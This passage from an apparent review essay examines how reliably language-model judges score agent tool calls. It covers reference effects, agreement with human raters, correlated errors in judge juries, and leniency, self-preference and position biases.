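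Elsewhere in the paper, Verma and colleagues describe the judges as too strict and say they penalise harmless changes of order, but the program penalises those too. In the transaction record, a sequence score of 0 or 0.5 would have brought the judge closer to the program. Gemini-2.5-Pro must have marked down many outputs whose tools, argument names and order largely matched the gold calls. It may have compared the argument values despite being told not to, but no published example shows whether it did. Greater strictness fits the Confetti results, where both GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro passed fewer responses when they were given the gold call.

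### A gold call from the wrong task

Verma and colleagues tested whether the content of the gold calls mattered by replacing each task's gold calls with those of another task of the same type. They tested two judges on Llama-3.3-70B's outputs. The figures below all come from this control experiment. Some differ from the main results by about three points, and Verma and colleagues don't explain why.

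| Judge | Difficulty | Correct gold calls | No gold calls | Another task's gold calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Easy | 90.7 | 95.7 | 92.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Medium | 86.4 | 92.1 | 86.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Hard | 78.9 | 84.6 | 78.9 |
| QwQ-32B | Easy | 96.6 | 95.6 | 95.5 |
| QwQ-32B | Medium | 92.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| QwQ-32B | Hard | 84.6 | 84.4 | 84.6 |

Gemini-2.5-Pro did as badly with wrong gold calls as with right ones, while QwQ-32B scored about the same with wrong gold calls as with none. Verma and colleagues conclude that Gemini-2.5-Pro anchors to any reference it gets, and that QwQ-32B reasons independently when the reference makes no sense.

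The figures fit better with another explanation, that the content of the gold calls made little difference to Gemini-2.5-Pro and something else about the prompt containing them made it stricter. If it had graded against another task's calls, it would have failed nearly everything, because the tools would not match. A judge that gave 0 on every point would have a match score of about 15% on the hard tasks. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 78.9%, so it was clearly ignoring most of the wrong reference. The added strictness could come from the presence of a reference or from the different instructions, and the control can't separate the two because it changed neither.

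The control shows little about QwQ-32B's independence on hard tasks. Even the correct gold calls raised its score on those tasks by only 0.2 points, compared with 3.1 points in the main results, so there was almost no benefit for a wrong set to remove.

### When judges do follow the reference

In other experiments, judges depended heavily on the reference. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, tested judges on argument values, which AgentJudgeBench leaves out. In references that named the correct value for an argument, they replaced it with a wrong one and left the rest of the text unchanged. The judges were two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.8-27B, and two scoring models that return a probability instead of text. On two benchmarks with errors made by real models, the judges' acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 points, and their acceptance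 of wrong values rose by 20 to 58.

Judges can also ignore a reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and told judges to grade by the reference regardless. On science questions with randomly chosen wrong references, GPT-4o's accuracy at grading by the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, because it kept rejecting answers that matched the reference but conflicted with its own answer. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. When the replacement reference agreed with the judge's own answer, accuracy hardly changed.

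These results suggest that a judge follows a reference most readily when it has no answer of its own. Its training may have covered the capital of Jamaica, but not a customer's order number. A wrong gold call is therefore likely to mislead the judge most on such private details, which are also what make gold calls useful.

The effect of a reference also depends on the kind of task. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) concludes that a reference helps when only one answer is acceptable and harms when it is one of many acceptable answers. In one of its tests, a reference raised a judge's balanced accuracy from 0.65 to 0.92, although part of that gain is mechanical because a correct answer repeats the reference. For summaries, which have many acceptable versions, a reference made a judge mark more correct sentences as wrong. That increase was significant under one scoring method (p = 0.047)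 but not under another (p = 0.133), so the evidence of harm is weak. In a tool call, an account number has only one acceptable value, while two independent checks can be run in either order.

### Writing a substitute for the gold call

Ma and colleagues also examined judging without a reference. In one of their examples, an agent searches for rental cars and then requests the details of one by its ID. The ID is correct, but it appears 2,946 characters into the search result, and the judges' prompt includes only the first 1,000. All four judges rejected the call.

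The problem comes from default values as well as from cutting off long results. Seven judges accepted correct values 14 to 51 points less often when the values were defaults from the tool schema that the user had not mentioned than when they appeared in the conversation, even though the defaults were in the prompt. So a reference-free judge can be too strict about values and too lenient about which tools an agent should have called, and a single pass rate would hide both errors.

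Ma and colleagues' remedy, DeRef, has a separate model write a substitute reference. This model reads the full history and the tool schema, but not the value under test, and states what the value should be and where it comes from. The judge then reads this reference along with its usual prompt. Ma and colleagues measured the result by AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a random correct value above a random wrong one, where 50% is chance. DeRef raised AUROC in all 12 combinations of four judges and three benchmarks, by 1.4 to 22.1 points.

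Judges gained at most 3 points when they wrote their own references from their shortened prompts. This agrees with Krumdick and colleagues' finding that a judge's own answer is a poor substitute for an expert's. References also helped more when a better model wrote them. On multi-step tasks with long tool results, Qwen3.8-27B reached 78.9% as a judge without references, 88.6% with references written by the smaller Qwen3-8B, and 95.1% with references written by Qwen3.8-27B.

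A developer without gold calls could use this method today, with one more model call per step. But the swapping experiment shows that if the written reference is wrong, the judge will often accept the wrong value, so Ma and colleagues recommend that a person or an independent check still review high-stakes calls.

### Temperature, reasoning and prompt format

Verma and colleagues also varied the judge's temperature, which controls how random its output is, and found almost no effect. Across three temperatures, match scores varied by at most 0.6 points when Qwen3-32B judged Llama-3.3-70B's outputs, and by at most 0.25 points when GPT-OSS-120B judged Llama-3.1-8B's.

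These are averages over thousands of records, and an average can be stable while individual verdicts change from run to run. Verma and colleagues did not count how often a repeated run reversed a verdict. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* found that judges' ratings of the same response changed between runs. A developer who acts on single verdicts should therefore probably run the judge more than once on some calls.

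Turning step-by-step reasoning on or off changed QwQ-32B's match scores by at most 0.3 points across 24 comparisons. This may have more to do with the task than with reasoning in general, because a judge told to ignore values and prefer full marks has little to work out. When Ma and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B the full history but no reference, reasoning raised its AUROC on argument values from 85.5% to 90.3%. A written reference without reasoning raised it to 96.0%, and using both gave 94.7%.

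The prompt's format had a larger but less consistent effect. Verma and colleagues compared the standard prompt, which defines each of the four scores and says when to give 0, 0.5 or 1, with a short prompt that asks for the same scores without defining them. Both prompts included the gold calls. For Qwen3-32B judging Llama-3.3-70B's outputs, the standard prompt was 4.8 to 6.5 points better. For QwQ-32B judging SmolLM3-3B's outputs, it was 3.9 points better on easy tasks and 2.4 points better on medium ones, but 0.8 points worse on hard ones.

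The standard prompt's default to full marks, which the short prompt lacks, may explain the reversal. The standard prompt's advantage shrinks as SmolLM3-3B's accuracy falls from 83.5% to 65.5%, as it would if the default helped on correct outputs and hurt on faulty ones. The standard prompt also describes the program's conventions, such as accepting placeholder values, so part of its advantage may come from this information about how the program scores.

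Changing the prompt can make judges stricter even when their overall accuracy stays about the same. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 judge designs, whose accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%. Going from the shortest prompt to a long, detailed one lowered the judges' leniency rate from 81.3% to 52.4%. Reasoning effort affected neither accuracy nor leniency. A developer who rewrites the judge's prompt between two tests may therefore see the pass rate fall even though the generator hasn't changed.

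## Agreement with human raters

A judge that agrees with a rule-based scorer shares the scorer's mistakes, so developers also compare judges with people. Many published agreement figures come from judges that were given considerable extra information. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an Apple test of agents that work with images, gave its judge the conditions for completing each task and a record of what had changed in the database. Jang and colleagues gave their phone-agent judge a list of criteria for each task. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026), a test of longer conversations with tools, gave its judge none of this information.

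| Study | Help for the judge | Human raters | Runs | Raw agreement | Kappa | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma, Feng and colleagues | Completion criteria and database changes | Three experts, each on every run | 100 | 86% | 0.71 | 89%, kappa 0.78 |
| Jang and colleagues | 4 to 13 criteria per task | Four people, each on different runs | 128 | 89% | 0.77 | Not reported |
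| Gholami and colleagues | None | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 0.68 | Not reported |

All three judges are reference-free in the narrow sense that none had a gold call in its prompt. But two of them were given criteria written by someone who knew the right outcome, and such criteria provide much of the information a gold call would. Only the ToolTurns judge had neither. The similar kappas don't show that the criteria made no difference, because the tasks, agents and judge models also differed.

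### With the gold calls

AgentJudgeBench gave its judges the most help by putting the gold calls in the prompt for half of their verdicts. To check the program that supplies the benchmark's reference scores, Verma and colleagues had one person mark 120 records from hard tasks on the same four points. The person's marks matched the program's 92.7% of the time overall, but only 82.5% of the time on parameter structure, compared with 92.5% to 98.3% on the other three points. With 120 marks per point, there were about 35 disagreements, 21 of them about parameter structure.

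The person accepted extra arguments that the program penalized. In the Portland example, the gold call contains only a location. If the generator adds `min_stars=3`, the program gives half credit for parameter structure, although the schema allows the argument. Verma and colleagues attribute nine disagreements about tool selection to a similar cause, where the generator called a redundant tool. (They give the total for tool selection as 21, but agreement of at least 92.5% allows no more than nine. The figure of 21 fits parameters.)

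The person may have been wrong to accept these extras. A three-star minimum hides cheaper hotels the user might have wanted, and a redundant call is harmless if it looks something up but not if it issues a refund. The benchmark leaves out argument values, so the check can't show how many of the extras would have caused harm.

The top-ranked judge also depended on the standard. QwQ-32B matched the program best when it had the gold calls, while GPT-OSS-120B matched the person best. This is weak evidence for preferring either, because on hard tasks with gold calls, the published match scores average 82.8% for QwQ-32B and 82.7% for GPT-OSS-120B, and a very small change could have reversed their order.

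### With completion criteria and database changes

MM-ToolSandBox has 511 tools across 16 simulated apps. An agent might have to read a photo of an event poster and add the event to a calendar. The judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, reads the whole conversation, including its images, calls and results. It decides separately whether the agent completed the task, followed the instructions, used tools validly, avoided side effects and got the information right. A run must meet all five criteria to pass. The judge doesn't require any particular sequence of calls.

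For the human check, Ma, Feng and colleagues sampled 20 runs from each of five agent set-ups. Three experts in tool-calling agents labelled all 100 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts, using the same instructions, criteria and database changes as the judge. By majority vote, 44 runs passed and 56 failed. The team then compared the verdicts of four judge models with the majority vote. The error counts below are calculated from the published rates.

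| Judge | Raw agreement | Kappa | Good runs it failed (of 44) | Bad runs it passed (of 56) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 87% | 0.74 | 3 | 10 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 86% | 0.71 | 12 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84% | 0.68 | 7 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 0.58 | 18 | 2 |

A judge that failed every run would have agreed with the experts on only 56% of runs, so all four judges were detecting real differences between good and bad runs. With 100 runs, the margin of error on Sonnet's kappa is about ±0.14, and the order of the top three could easily be due to chance. The judges differed more clearly in the kinds of errors they made. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 rarely passed a bad run but failed many good ones, while Qwen passed many bad runs and rarely failed a good one.

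The rule that a run must pass on all five points may explain some of this strictness. If a judge had an independent 6% chance of wrongly failing a good run on each point, it would fail 27% of good runs (1 − 0.94⁵), which is Sonnet's actual rate.

Ma, Feng and colleagues chose Sonnet because its passes are trustworthy, and they describe the resulting success rates as a lower bound. The true rates could be a good deal higher. Sonnet passed the best agent, Claude 4.5 Opus, on 48.8% of the benchmark's tasks. The Rogan–Gladen correction, with Sonnet's error rates from the human check, gives:

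θ = (0.488 − 0.036) / (0.727 − 0.036) = 0.65

The same correction gives 55% with Gemini's verdicts and 54% with Qwen's. These estimates are rough because they rest on 100 labelled runs and assume that each judge errs as often on Opus's runs as on the others. Still, the paper's headline result, that even the best model succeeds less than half the time, may be partly due to the choice of a strict judge.

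The study is also the only one of the three to report how often people agreed with each other. Pairs of experts agreed on 89% of runs, with a kappa of 0.78. Ma, Feng and colleagues treat this kappa as a ceiling and note that Sonnet's 0.71 is close. But they compared the experts with each other and Sonnet with the majority vote, which is a steadier standard than any one person. The published figures imply that the experts split two to one on 16 runs and were unanimous on 84. On average, then, each expert matched the majority on about 95% of runs, compared with 86% for Sonnet. This comparison slightly favors the experts, because each expert's vote helped form the majority, but the gap between Sonnet and a single expert is probably wider than the two kappas suggest.

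A judge can also agree well with people on one question and poorly on another. Sonnet's second job in the benchmark was to decide whether the language model playing the user had behaved plausibly. One person labelled the same 100 runs on this question and passed 90. Sonnet agreed with that person on 77% of the runs, whereas a judge that passed every run would have agreed on 90%. Sonnet caught only 4 of the 10 failures, and its kappa was 0.14.

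### With a list of criteria

Jang and colleagues' iOSWorld is further from tool calling, because its agents mostly tap and swipe on a simulated phone. The judge receives screenshots, the agent's actions, its final answer and the criteria for the task. A coding agent drafted the criteria with access to the apps' source code and data, and people then reviewed them, so the criteria contain a good deal of information about the right outcome.

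The study is useful here because Jang and colleagues ran six judges on the same 128 human-rated runs.

| Judge | Kappa with people | Runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.77 | 39% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.72 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.67 | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 20% |

The margin of error on GPT-5.4 Mini's kappa is about ±0.11, so only GPT-5.4 clearly agreed less with people than the other judges did. GPT-5.4 also came last in MM-ToolSandBox, and in both tests it rejected many runs that people passed. It may have applied the written criteria more literally than people did, though neither team tested this. A developer who picks the most capable model available as a judge may therefore get one that rejects a lot of good work.

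The four annotators each rated different runs, so we can't know how often they would have agreed with each other. The published judge's kappa with individual annotators ranged from 0.64 to 0.92. The annotator with the lowest kappa had the highest, 0.72, on the separate criteria. Jang and colleagues infer that this person's disagreements with the judge came from borderline runs that met most criteria but not all. That is plausible, but because only one person rated each run, we can't tell whether the low kappa came from difficult runs or an unusual rater.

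The annotators also marked 1,094 separate criteria, and the judge agreed with them on 86%, with a kappa of 0.69. It made no errors on the criteria about taps and swipes, but there were only 29 of these, so the true error rate could still be around 10%. It was wrong on 12% of the criteria about sending, submitting or confirming something, and on 15% of those about whether the agent had reported the right answer. Entering text, the category closest to an argument value, had only 19 criteria, and the judge was wrong on two of them.

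Agreement also depended on how much of the run the judge read at once. In another version, the judge looked at each screenshot separately, and a criterion counted as met if any one screenshot seemed to show it. This judge wrongly accepted 188 criteria, against 79 for the judge that read the whole run, and its kappa on whole tasks fell to 0.61. Judging tool calls one at a time and combining the verdicts this way could produce similarly lenient results.

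All 128 runs came from one agent, Claude Opus 4.6. Jang and colleagues also collected human labels for two other agents, and the published judge agreed with those labels less often. It agreed on 75% of 32 runs by Gemini 3 Flash (kappa 0.49) and 81% of 32 runs by GPT-5.4 Mini (kappa 0.60). These samples were small and labelled less carefully, so the drop may be partly noise.

### Without criteria or gold calls

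ToolTurns most closely matches the situation of a developer who has no gold labels. Each of its 2,620 conversations opens with a vague request, such as asking when the "big game" is, and continues with two follow-up questions. The judge, gpt-oss, assesses each of the three requests separately. It receives the request, the relevant part of the conversation, the tool calls with their results, and the final answer. It does not receive the correct answer or a description of what the task requires.

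The judge's kappa of 0.68 with people is encouraging given how little help it had, but Gholami and colleagues do not report the raw agreement. The judge passed 62% of requests, averaged over nine agents. If people passed the same share of the sample they rated, a kappa of 0.68 would correspond to raw agreement of about 85%. The paper also omits the number of raters and the sample size, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error for either figure.

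The prompt also instructs the judge to decide whether the assistant met the user's need, "not how polished the tool usage was", so an agent that reached the right answer despite a badly chosen call would pass.

A second set of scores assesses the tool calls more directly. The same judge rates each conversation on five-level scales for consistency, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability. Relevance, for example, covers whether the tools and their arguments suited the request. The judge's agreement with people on these scores was 0.53, measured by a weighted kappa. This measure weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a difference of one level counts a sixteenth as much as a difference of four. Gholami and colleagues do not report agreement for each criterion, so agreement on relevance alone could be higher or lower.

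Quality and success scores can disagree. In one conversation, a user asked about the Samsung Galaxy S23, but the tool's list of brands stopped at Lenovo. GPT-5.4-mini reported the problem and gave up. It scored 0.925 out of 1 for quality but failed all three requests. Claude Opus 4.8 explained that the phone database was unreliable and described the phone from memory. It scored 0.60 for quality and passed all three. Across the nine agents, the rankings by quality and by success had a correlation of only 0.23, so human agreement with one score does not support the other.

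Verma and colleagues cite 87.1% agreement with people for ToolEval, the ChatGPT judge from 2023. This is the oldest such figure for tool use. It is not corrected for chance agreement, so its meaning depends on how many runs passed. If people and the judge each passed half of the runs, it corresponds to a kappa of 0.74. If each passed 80%, kappa is 0.60, and at 90% it is 0.28. Verma and colleagues also cite 88% to 96% agreement for GeoBenchX, which used a panel of three judges. They criticize all such results as single totals from small samples, with no breakdown by difficulty.

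StableToolBench, a later version of ToolLLM's benchmark, replaced live tools with stored responses to make results more repeatable. Where no stored response existed, a language model wrote one. Identical calls are then less likely to pass one day and fail the next because an outside service has changed, but the verdicts can still be wrong.

Laskar and colleagues' Confetti comparison was partly reference-free, but its 52–48 split covers only disputed verdicts, so it does not give an overall rate of agreement. That leaves ToolTurns as the best evidence on how well reference-free judges agree with people, but it concerns whether the user got a good answer. None of these studies measures how often people and a reference-free judge agree that a particular argument value is right.

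### What agreement with people can establish

One ToolTurns conversation shows how a judge and a person could agree and both be wrong. A user had a meeting at 11:00 Central Time on 30 September and asked what time that was on the Pacific coast. The simulated tool applied the winter offset and returned 8:00. Claude Opus 4.8 accounted for daylight saving time, which was still in force, and correctly answered 9:00. The judge failed the answer for contradicting the tool. A human rater given the same instruction to check answers against the tool results might well have failed it too, and the case would then have counted as agreement.

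High agreement is good evidence that a judge applies roughly the same standard as its raters, but it doesn't show that the standard is right. In the Samsung case, as with the Confetti answer about Kingston, the right verdict depends on whether the company lets the agent answer from memory. Raters who receive no guidance on this will tend to judge by what they would have liked as users.

People also overlook wrong values. For example, one of Confetti's gold calls contains a wrong account number. A wrong account number looks much like a correct one, so a rater skimming a long log for signs of trouble has little reason to stop at it.

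The MM-ToolSandBox results suggest that such errors are common. The judge classified 53% of Claude 4.5 Opus's failures as runs where the agent took the right actions with wrong information, typically from a misread image. The experts could check these runs against the recorded database changes. Raters who saw only the conversation would probably catch fewer of these errors, and if the judge missed the same ones, measured agreement would rise.

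Ma, Feng and colleagues deliberately gave people exactly the same material as the judge, so that any disagreement would reflect judgment and not unequal information. This is the right design for measuring agreement, but it has a drawback for finding out what a judge misses. For that, raters need more than the judge has, such as access to the customer's records or time to repeat the lookup. Planted errors of the kind Mohammadi used can also show what a judge misses.

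The three experts in Apple's study disagreed on 16 of 100 runs, although they shared written criteria and could see what the agent had changed. Raters without criteria would probably disagree more often, over cases like the generator that asked for dates before searching for a Portland hotel. A developer who collects labels should therefore have at least two people rate some of the same calls, and should ask them to mark "this value is wrong" separately from "I would have done this differently". A judge that disagrees with people about whether a value is wrong has missed an error or raised a false alarm, while disagreement about preferences may only mean that the instructions to the judge or the raters were unclear.

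## Agreement between judge families and the biases behind it

A developer who has no human labels can still compare judges with each other. Verma and colleagues compared every pair of the six judges in AgentJudgeBench. With the gold calls in the prompt, two judges gave the same mark 79.1% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.42. Without the gold calls, agreement rose to 92.6% and kappa to 0.56. The judges agreed more when they had less information, which is a good reason not to treat agreement as a sign of accuracy.

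### Full marks by default

Much of the extra agreement without the gold calls comes from judges giving full marks to nearly everything. The published averages imply that chance agreement was about 64% with the gold calls and 83% without them. Two judges would agree 83% of the time by chance if each gave full marks to a random 91% of outputs. Verma and colleagues also attribute the higher agreement to the prompt, which makes full marks the default. With the gold calls, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B gave the same mark 70% of the time, mainly because GPT-OSS-20B often gave 0.5 where Claude gave 1. Without the gold calls, both usually gave 1, and their agreement rose to 90%.

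Kappa rose too, so the judges agreed somewhat more beyond chance. This may only be because the same generous instructions led them to mark down the same few outputs and overlook the same errors.

Judges from the same company agreed with each other about as much as judges from different companies. With the gold calls, the three pairs of OpenAI judges had an average kappa of 0.43, and the 12 pairs from different companies averaged 0.42. The pair that agreed most was Alibaba's QwQ-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.61. Without the gold calls, judges of similar size agreed more than judges of very different size. That result is uncertain because the sizes of the three proprietary judges aren't public.

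Verma and colleagues also combined the six judges into a jury. On hard tasks, its match score was 82.5% with the gold calls and 79.5% without them. The average judge scored 80.9% and 78.6%, and the best judge 82.8% and 79.7%. The jury was slightly better than the average judge but no better than the best one. Combining the judges changes nothing when all six give the same mark. Some of the deviations they share probably come from the program, since every judge that accepts two harmless calls in swapped order disagrees with it in the same way.

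### Shared errors and the limits of voting

A jury relies on its judges making different mistakes, so that the majority can correct them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) traces the current enthusiasm for juries to a 2024 paper by Pat Verga and colleagues, in which a panel of smaller, diverse models did better than single large judges on six datasets. The mathematical argument dates to 1785, when Condorcet showed that a majority vote approaches certainty of being right as voters are added, provided that each voter is right more often than not and errs independently of the others.

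A small calculation shows how much depends on independence. Suppose each judge is right on 80% of calls. If half of its errors are shared, there are 10% of calls on which every judge is wrong, perhaps because the prompt leaves out the refund policy. On the other 90%, each judge errs independently one time in nine. The accuracy of a majority vote is then:

| | One judge | Three judges | Nine judges |
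|---|---|---|---|
| All errors independent | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| Half of the errors shared | 80% | 87% | 90% |

With shared errors, no number of judges can get past 90%. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent judges, where k is the size of the jury and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

In the example φ is 0.44, so nine judges are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two.

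Real juries give similar results. Kohli had nine models from seven families label 1,000 items from each of three datasets, which test whether a model can tell what follows from a text. Each item had labels from 100 people. A fourth dataset, RewardBench, tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers.

| Test | Jury of nine | Best single judge | Effective judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.18 |
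| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 1.99 |

Mixing judges from different families helped little. On MNLI, the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most alike (φ = 0.60). Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy barely improved the result.

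Ambiguous items explain at most some of the overlap in the judges' errors. If people split 55 to 45 on an item and all nine judges choose the minority reading, the study counts nine identical errors. But when Kohli checked the items on which at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent judges.

The 2024 result can still be right. Kohli points out that it compared the panel with the average judge, which is easier to beat than the best one. A developer without labels doesn't know which judge is best, so a panel offers some protection against picking a bad one.

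Other studies differ on how strong the correlation is but agree that it matters. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges provided as much evidence on RewardBench as 3.51 independent ones. Repeated votes from one model are much less independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that the errors in repeated Qwen3 votes had a correlation of at least 0.94, and that going from one vote to five raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Mohammadi's majority vote over three runs of the same judge failed in the same way on invented promises.

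None of these studies measured correlated errors on tool calls. The closest evidence is the jury result from AgentJudgeBench. A program that checks the schema and traces identifiers is probably a more promising partner for a judge than another language model, because it fails for different reasons. Disagreement within a jury can also help decide what people should review. On MNLI, the majority was right on 90.9% of the items where Kohli's judges were unanimous and on 63.1% of the rest. A 9% error rate is still far too high to accept every unanimous verdict on refunds.

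### Leniency

Leniency is the bias with the clearest evidence for tool calls. The prompt can cause it, as in AgentJudgeBench, where the prompt makes full marks the default. But judges also tend to accept whatever looks plausible on its own.

Verma and colleagues measured this bias for two judges by subtracting the program's score from the judge's mark. GPT-OSS-120B was lenient with every generator, by 0.05 to 0.10 on average. GPT-5.4 was close to neutral, between −0.02 and +0.03, but its average combines errors in opposite directions. On Llama-3.3-70B's outputs, it was 0.08 too strict about the choice of tools and 0.05 too lenient about the structure of the arguments.

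The way a developer combines verdicts can also make the overall result more lenient. In Jang and colleagues' study, the judge that assessed phone screenshots one at a time accepted 83% of the criteria in an average run, while people accepted 70%. Each extra screenshot gave the judge another chance to wrongly accept a criterion. The judge that read whole runs was too strict about as often as it was too lenient.

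A neutral default is the easiest remedy, and in AgentJudgeBench it helped most with weak generators. The developer should also plant some known errors, because a lenient judge and a good generator can produce the same pass rate.

### Self-preference

A judge shows self-preference if it scores its own or its family's outputs higher than their quality warrants. Zheng and colleagues reported signs of it in 2023, and a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues linked it to models' ability to recognise their own summaries. These early results are hard to interpret because, as *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) explains, a high win rate for a judge's own answers may mean only that the judge writes good answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) dealt with this by comparing the judge's scores for its own answers with separate "gold" judgments of them.

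Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, also found that a judge often votes for its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it, and that it might have voted for another model's wrong answer too. They replaced the judge's answer with an equally poor one from another model and counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers a 39% chance of winning, but only 7 of those 39 percentage points were specific to its own answers. For Gemma 2 9B, the figure was 23 of 44 points. When the team applied this test to four earlier studies, about half of the results lost statistical significance.

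The remaining effect seems to extend to other models in the judge's family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open-weight families compare chat answers from the same four families, though no judge assessed its own answers. Measuring only whether a judge prefers its own family's answers mixes bias with answer quality. By that measure Qwen looked heavily biased (16 points) and Yi not at all, but Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst.

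Awuni and colleagues instead kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. All four families got more support from their own judge than from the other three, by 3.4 points for Llama, 7.6 for Qwen and Yi, and 8.4 for Gemma. Familiarity is a likely cause, since text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it per word, and controlling for this reduced the measured family effect by 61%.

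Not every study finds self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections well above those of other models, but nearly every other judge also ranked them among the best. After the researchers controlled for quality, ten judges showed no significant self-preference overall. Individual judges varied widely, however, so developers should test the one they use.

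### The eight-point gap on Confetti

Laskar and colleagues published enough figures to try the fixed-answer method on tool calls. They noticed that Gemini-2.5-Pro tended to favour Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live, but didn't measure by how much. The table shows, in points, Gemini-2.5-Pro's average score minus GPT-5's for the same responses.

| Model judged | Without gold call | With gold call |
|---|---|---|
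| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live (Google) | +8.1 | +3.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni (Alibaba) | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 (OpenAI) | +0.4 | −2.4 |

Qwen3-Omni belongs to neither judge's family, so it shows whether one judge is more lenient in general. Without the gold call, the two judges were almost equally lenient with it. Subtracting that difference leaves an excess for the Gemini model:

8.1 − 0.5 = 7.6 points

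Gemini-2.5-Pro scored the Gemini model 6.0 to 10.9 points higher than the other judge did with each of the six voices. For the other two models, the judges differed by at most 3 points in either direction with any voice.

With the gold call, the excess shrinks to 2.6 points, but GPT-5 then also scores OpenAI's model 2.4 points higher than Gemini-2.5-Pro does, or 3.0 points higher after the same correction. Family preference would produce this pattern, and the size is similar to what Awuni and colleagues found for chat.

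Both judges read the same responses from the Gemini model, so the quality of those responses can't explain the gap. But the judges may apply different standards that matter more for one model. In the Portland case, Gemini-2.5-Pro accepted a question about dates and GPT-5 did not. If Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live asks many such questions, a judge that accepts them will score it higher regardless of who built it. Giving both judges the gold call would also narrow a gap caused by different standards, because the gold call shows that a tool call was expected.

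The evidence for this explanation is mixed. On When2Call, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live was the most likely to miss a needed tool call. On Confetti, however, it made fewer wrong decisions about whether or how to use a tool, with about 59 against 95 for GPT-Realtime-1.5 and 100 for Qwen3-Omni. These counts cover only the requests that each model got right in text but wrong in audio.

Human labels on the disputed responses would help show which judge is right. The 8.1-point gap is about 149 of 1,833 responses. It would arise, for example, if Gemini-2.5-Pro alone passed 200 of the Gemini model's responses and GPT-5 alone passed 51. If people judged 160 of those 200 to be correct, GPT-5 was too strict and Gemini-2.5-Pro was mostly right. If they judged only 40 to be correct, Gemini-2.5-Pro wrongly passed 160 responses that GPT-5 rejected.

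Labels for the other two models would then show whether model family affects the judge's mistakes. If Gemini-2.5-Pro's mistaken passes went mainly to Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live, favouritism would be the most likely explanation, because Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live has the highest soft accuracy and so probably made the fewest errors for a judge to miss.

Laskar and colleagues already have expert preferences for 200 disputed verdicts, but they don't break down the 52–48 result by model. They could do so without collecting more data. With about 67 cases per model, the margin of error would be 12 points, so only a strong effect would show.

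### GPT-5.4 and its own call sequences

GPT-5.4 was both a judge and a generator in AgentJudgeBench, so Verma and colleagues checked whether it favoured itself. Overall it did not, as its marks for its own outputs averaged 0.012 above the program's scores, well within its range for the other generators. When scoring the order of calls, however, it marked its own outputs 0.172 too high, compared with at most 0.008 too high for any other generator.

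This may be self-preference, but the program's position-by-position rule for sequences is an obvious alternative explanation. If GPT-5.4's plans often leave out an early step or swap two independent ones, any judge that assesses whether the order makes sense will score them higher than the program does. Separating the two explanations requires checking whether other judges scored GPT-5.4's sequences above the program by the same amount. Verma and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B as a control, but published only its average over all four points.

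The match scores hint that GPT-5.4 was not uniquely lenient on its own outputs. At every difficulty, with and without the gold calls, it was among the three judges closest to the program on those outputs. It would probably have ranked lower if it had been uniquely lenient on one of the four points. On coverage, it was also stricter on its own outputs than on any other generator's.

The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different family than any of the generators. For the three Confetti models, that would exclude GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and the open-weight Qwen3 judges. If no such judge is available, comparing the scores of two judges from different families can at least reveal a gap like the one for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live, whereas averaging the scores would hide it.

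### Position

In pairwise comparison, many judges favour an answer because of its position. The judges in Awuni and colleagues' study chose the first answer 78% of the time, and 55.4% of their verdicts reversed when the answers swapped places. Gemma's verdicts reversed 78.8% of the time.

Random error can't produce such rates. If a judge picks a given answer with probability p each time, independently of the order, its two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. A higher rate means the order affects the verdict.

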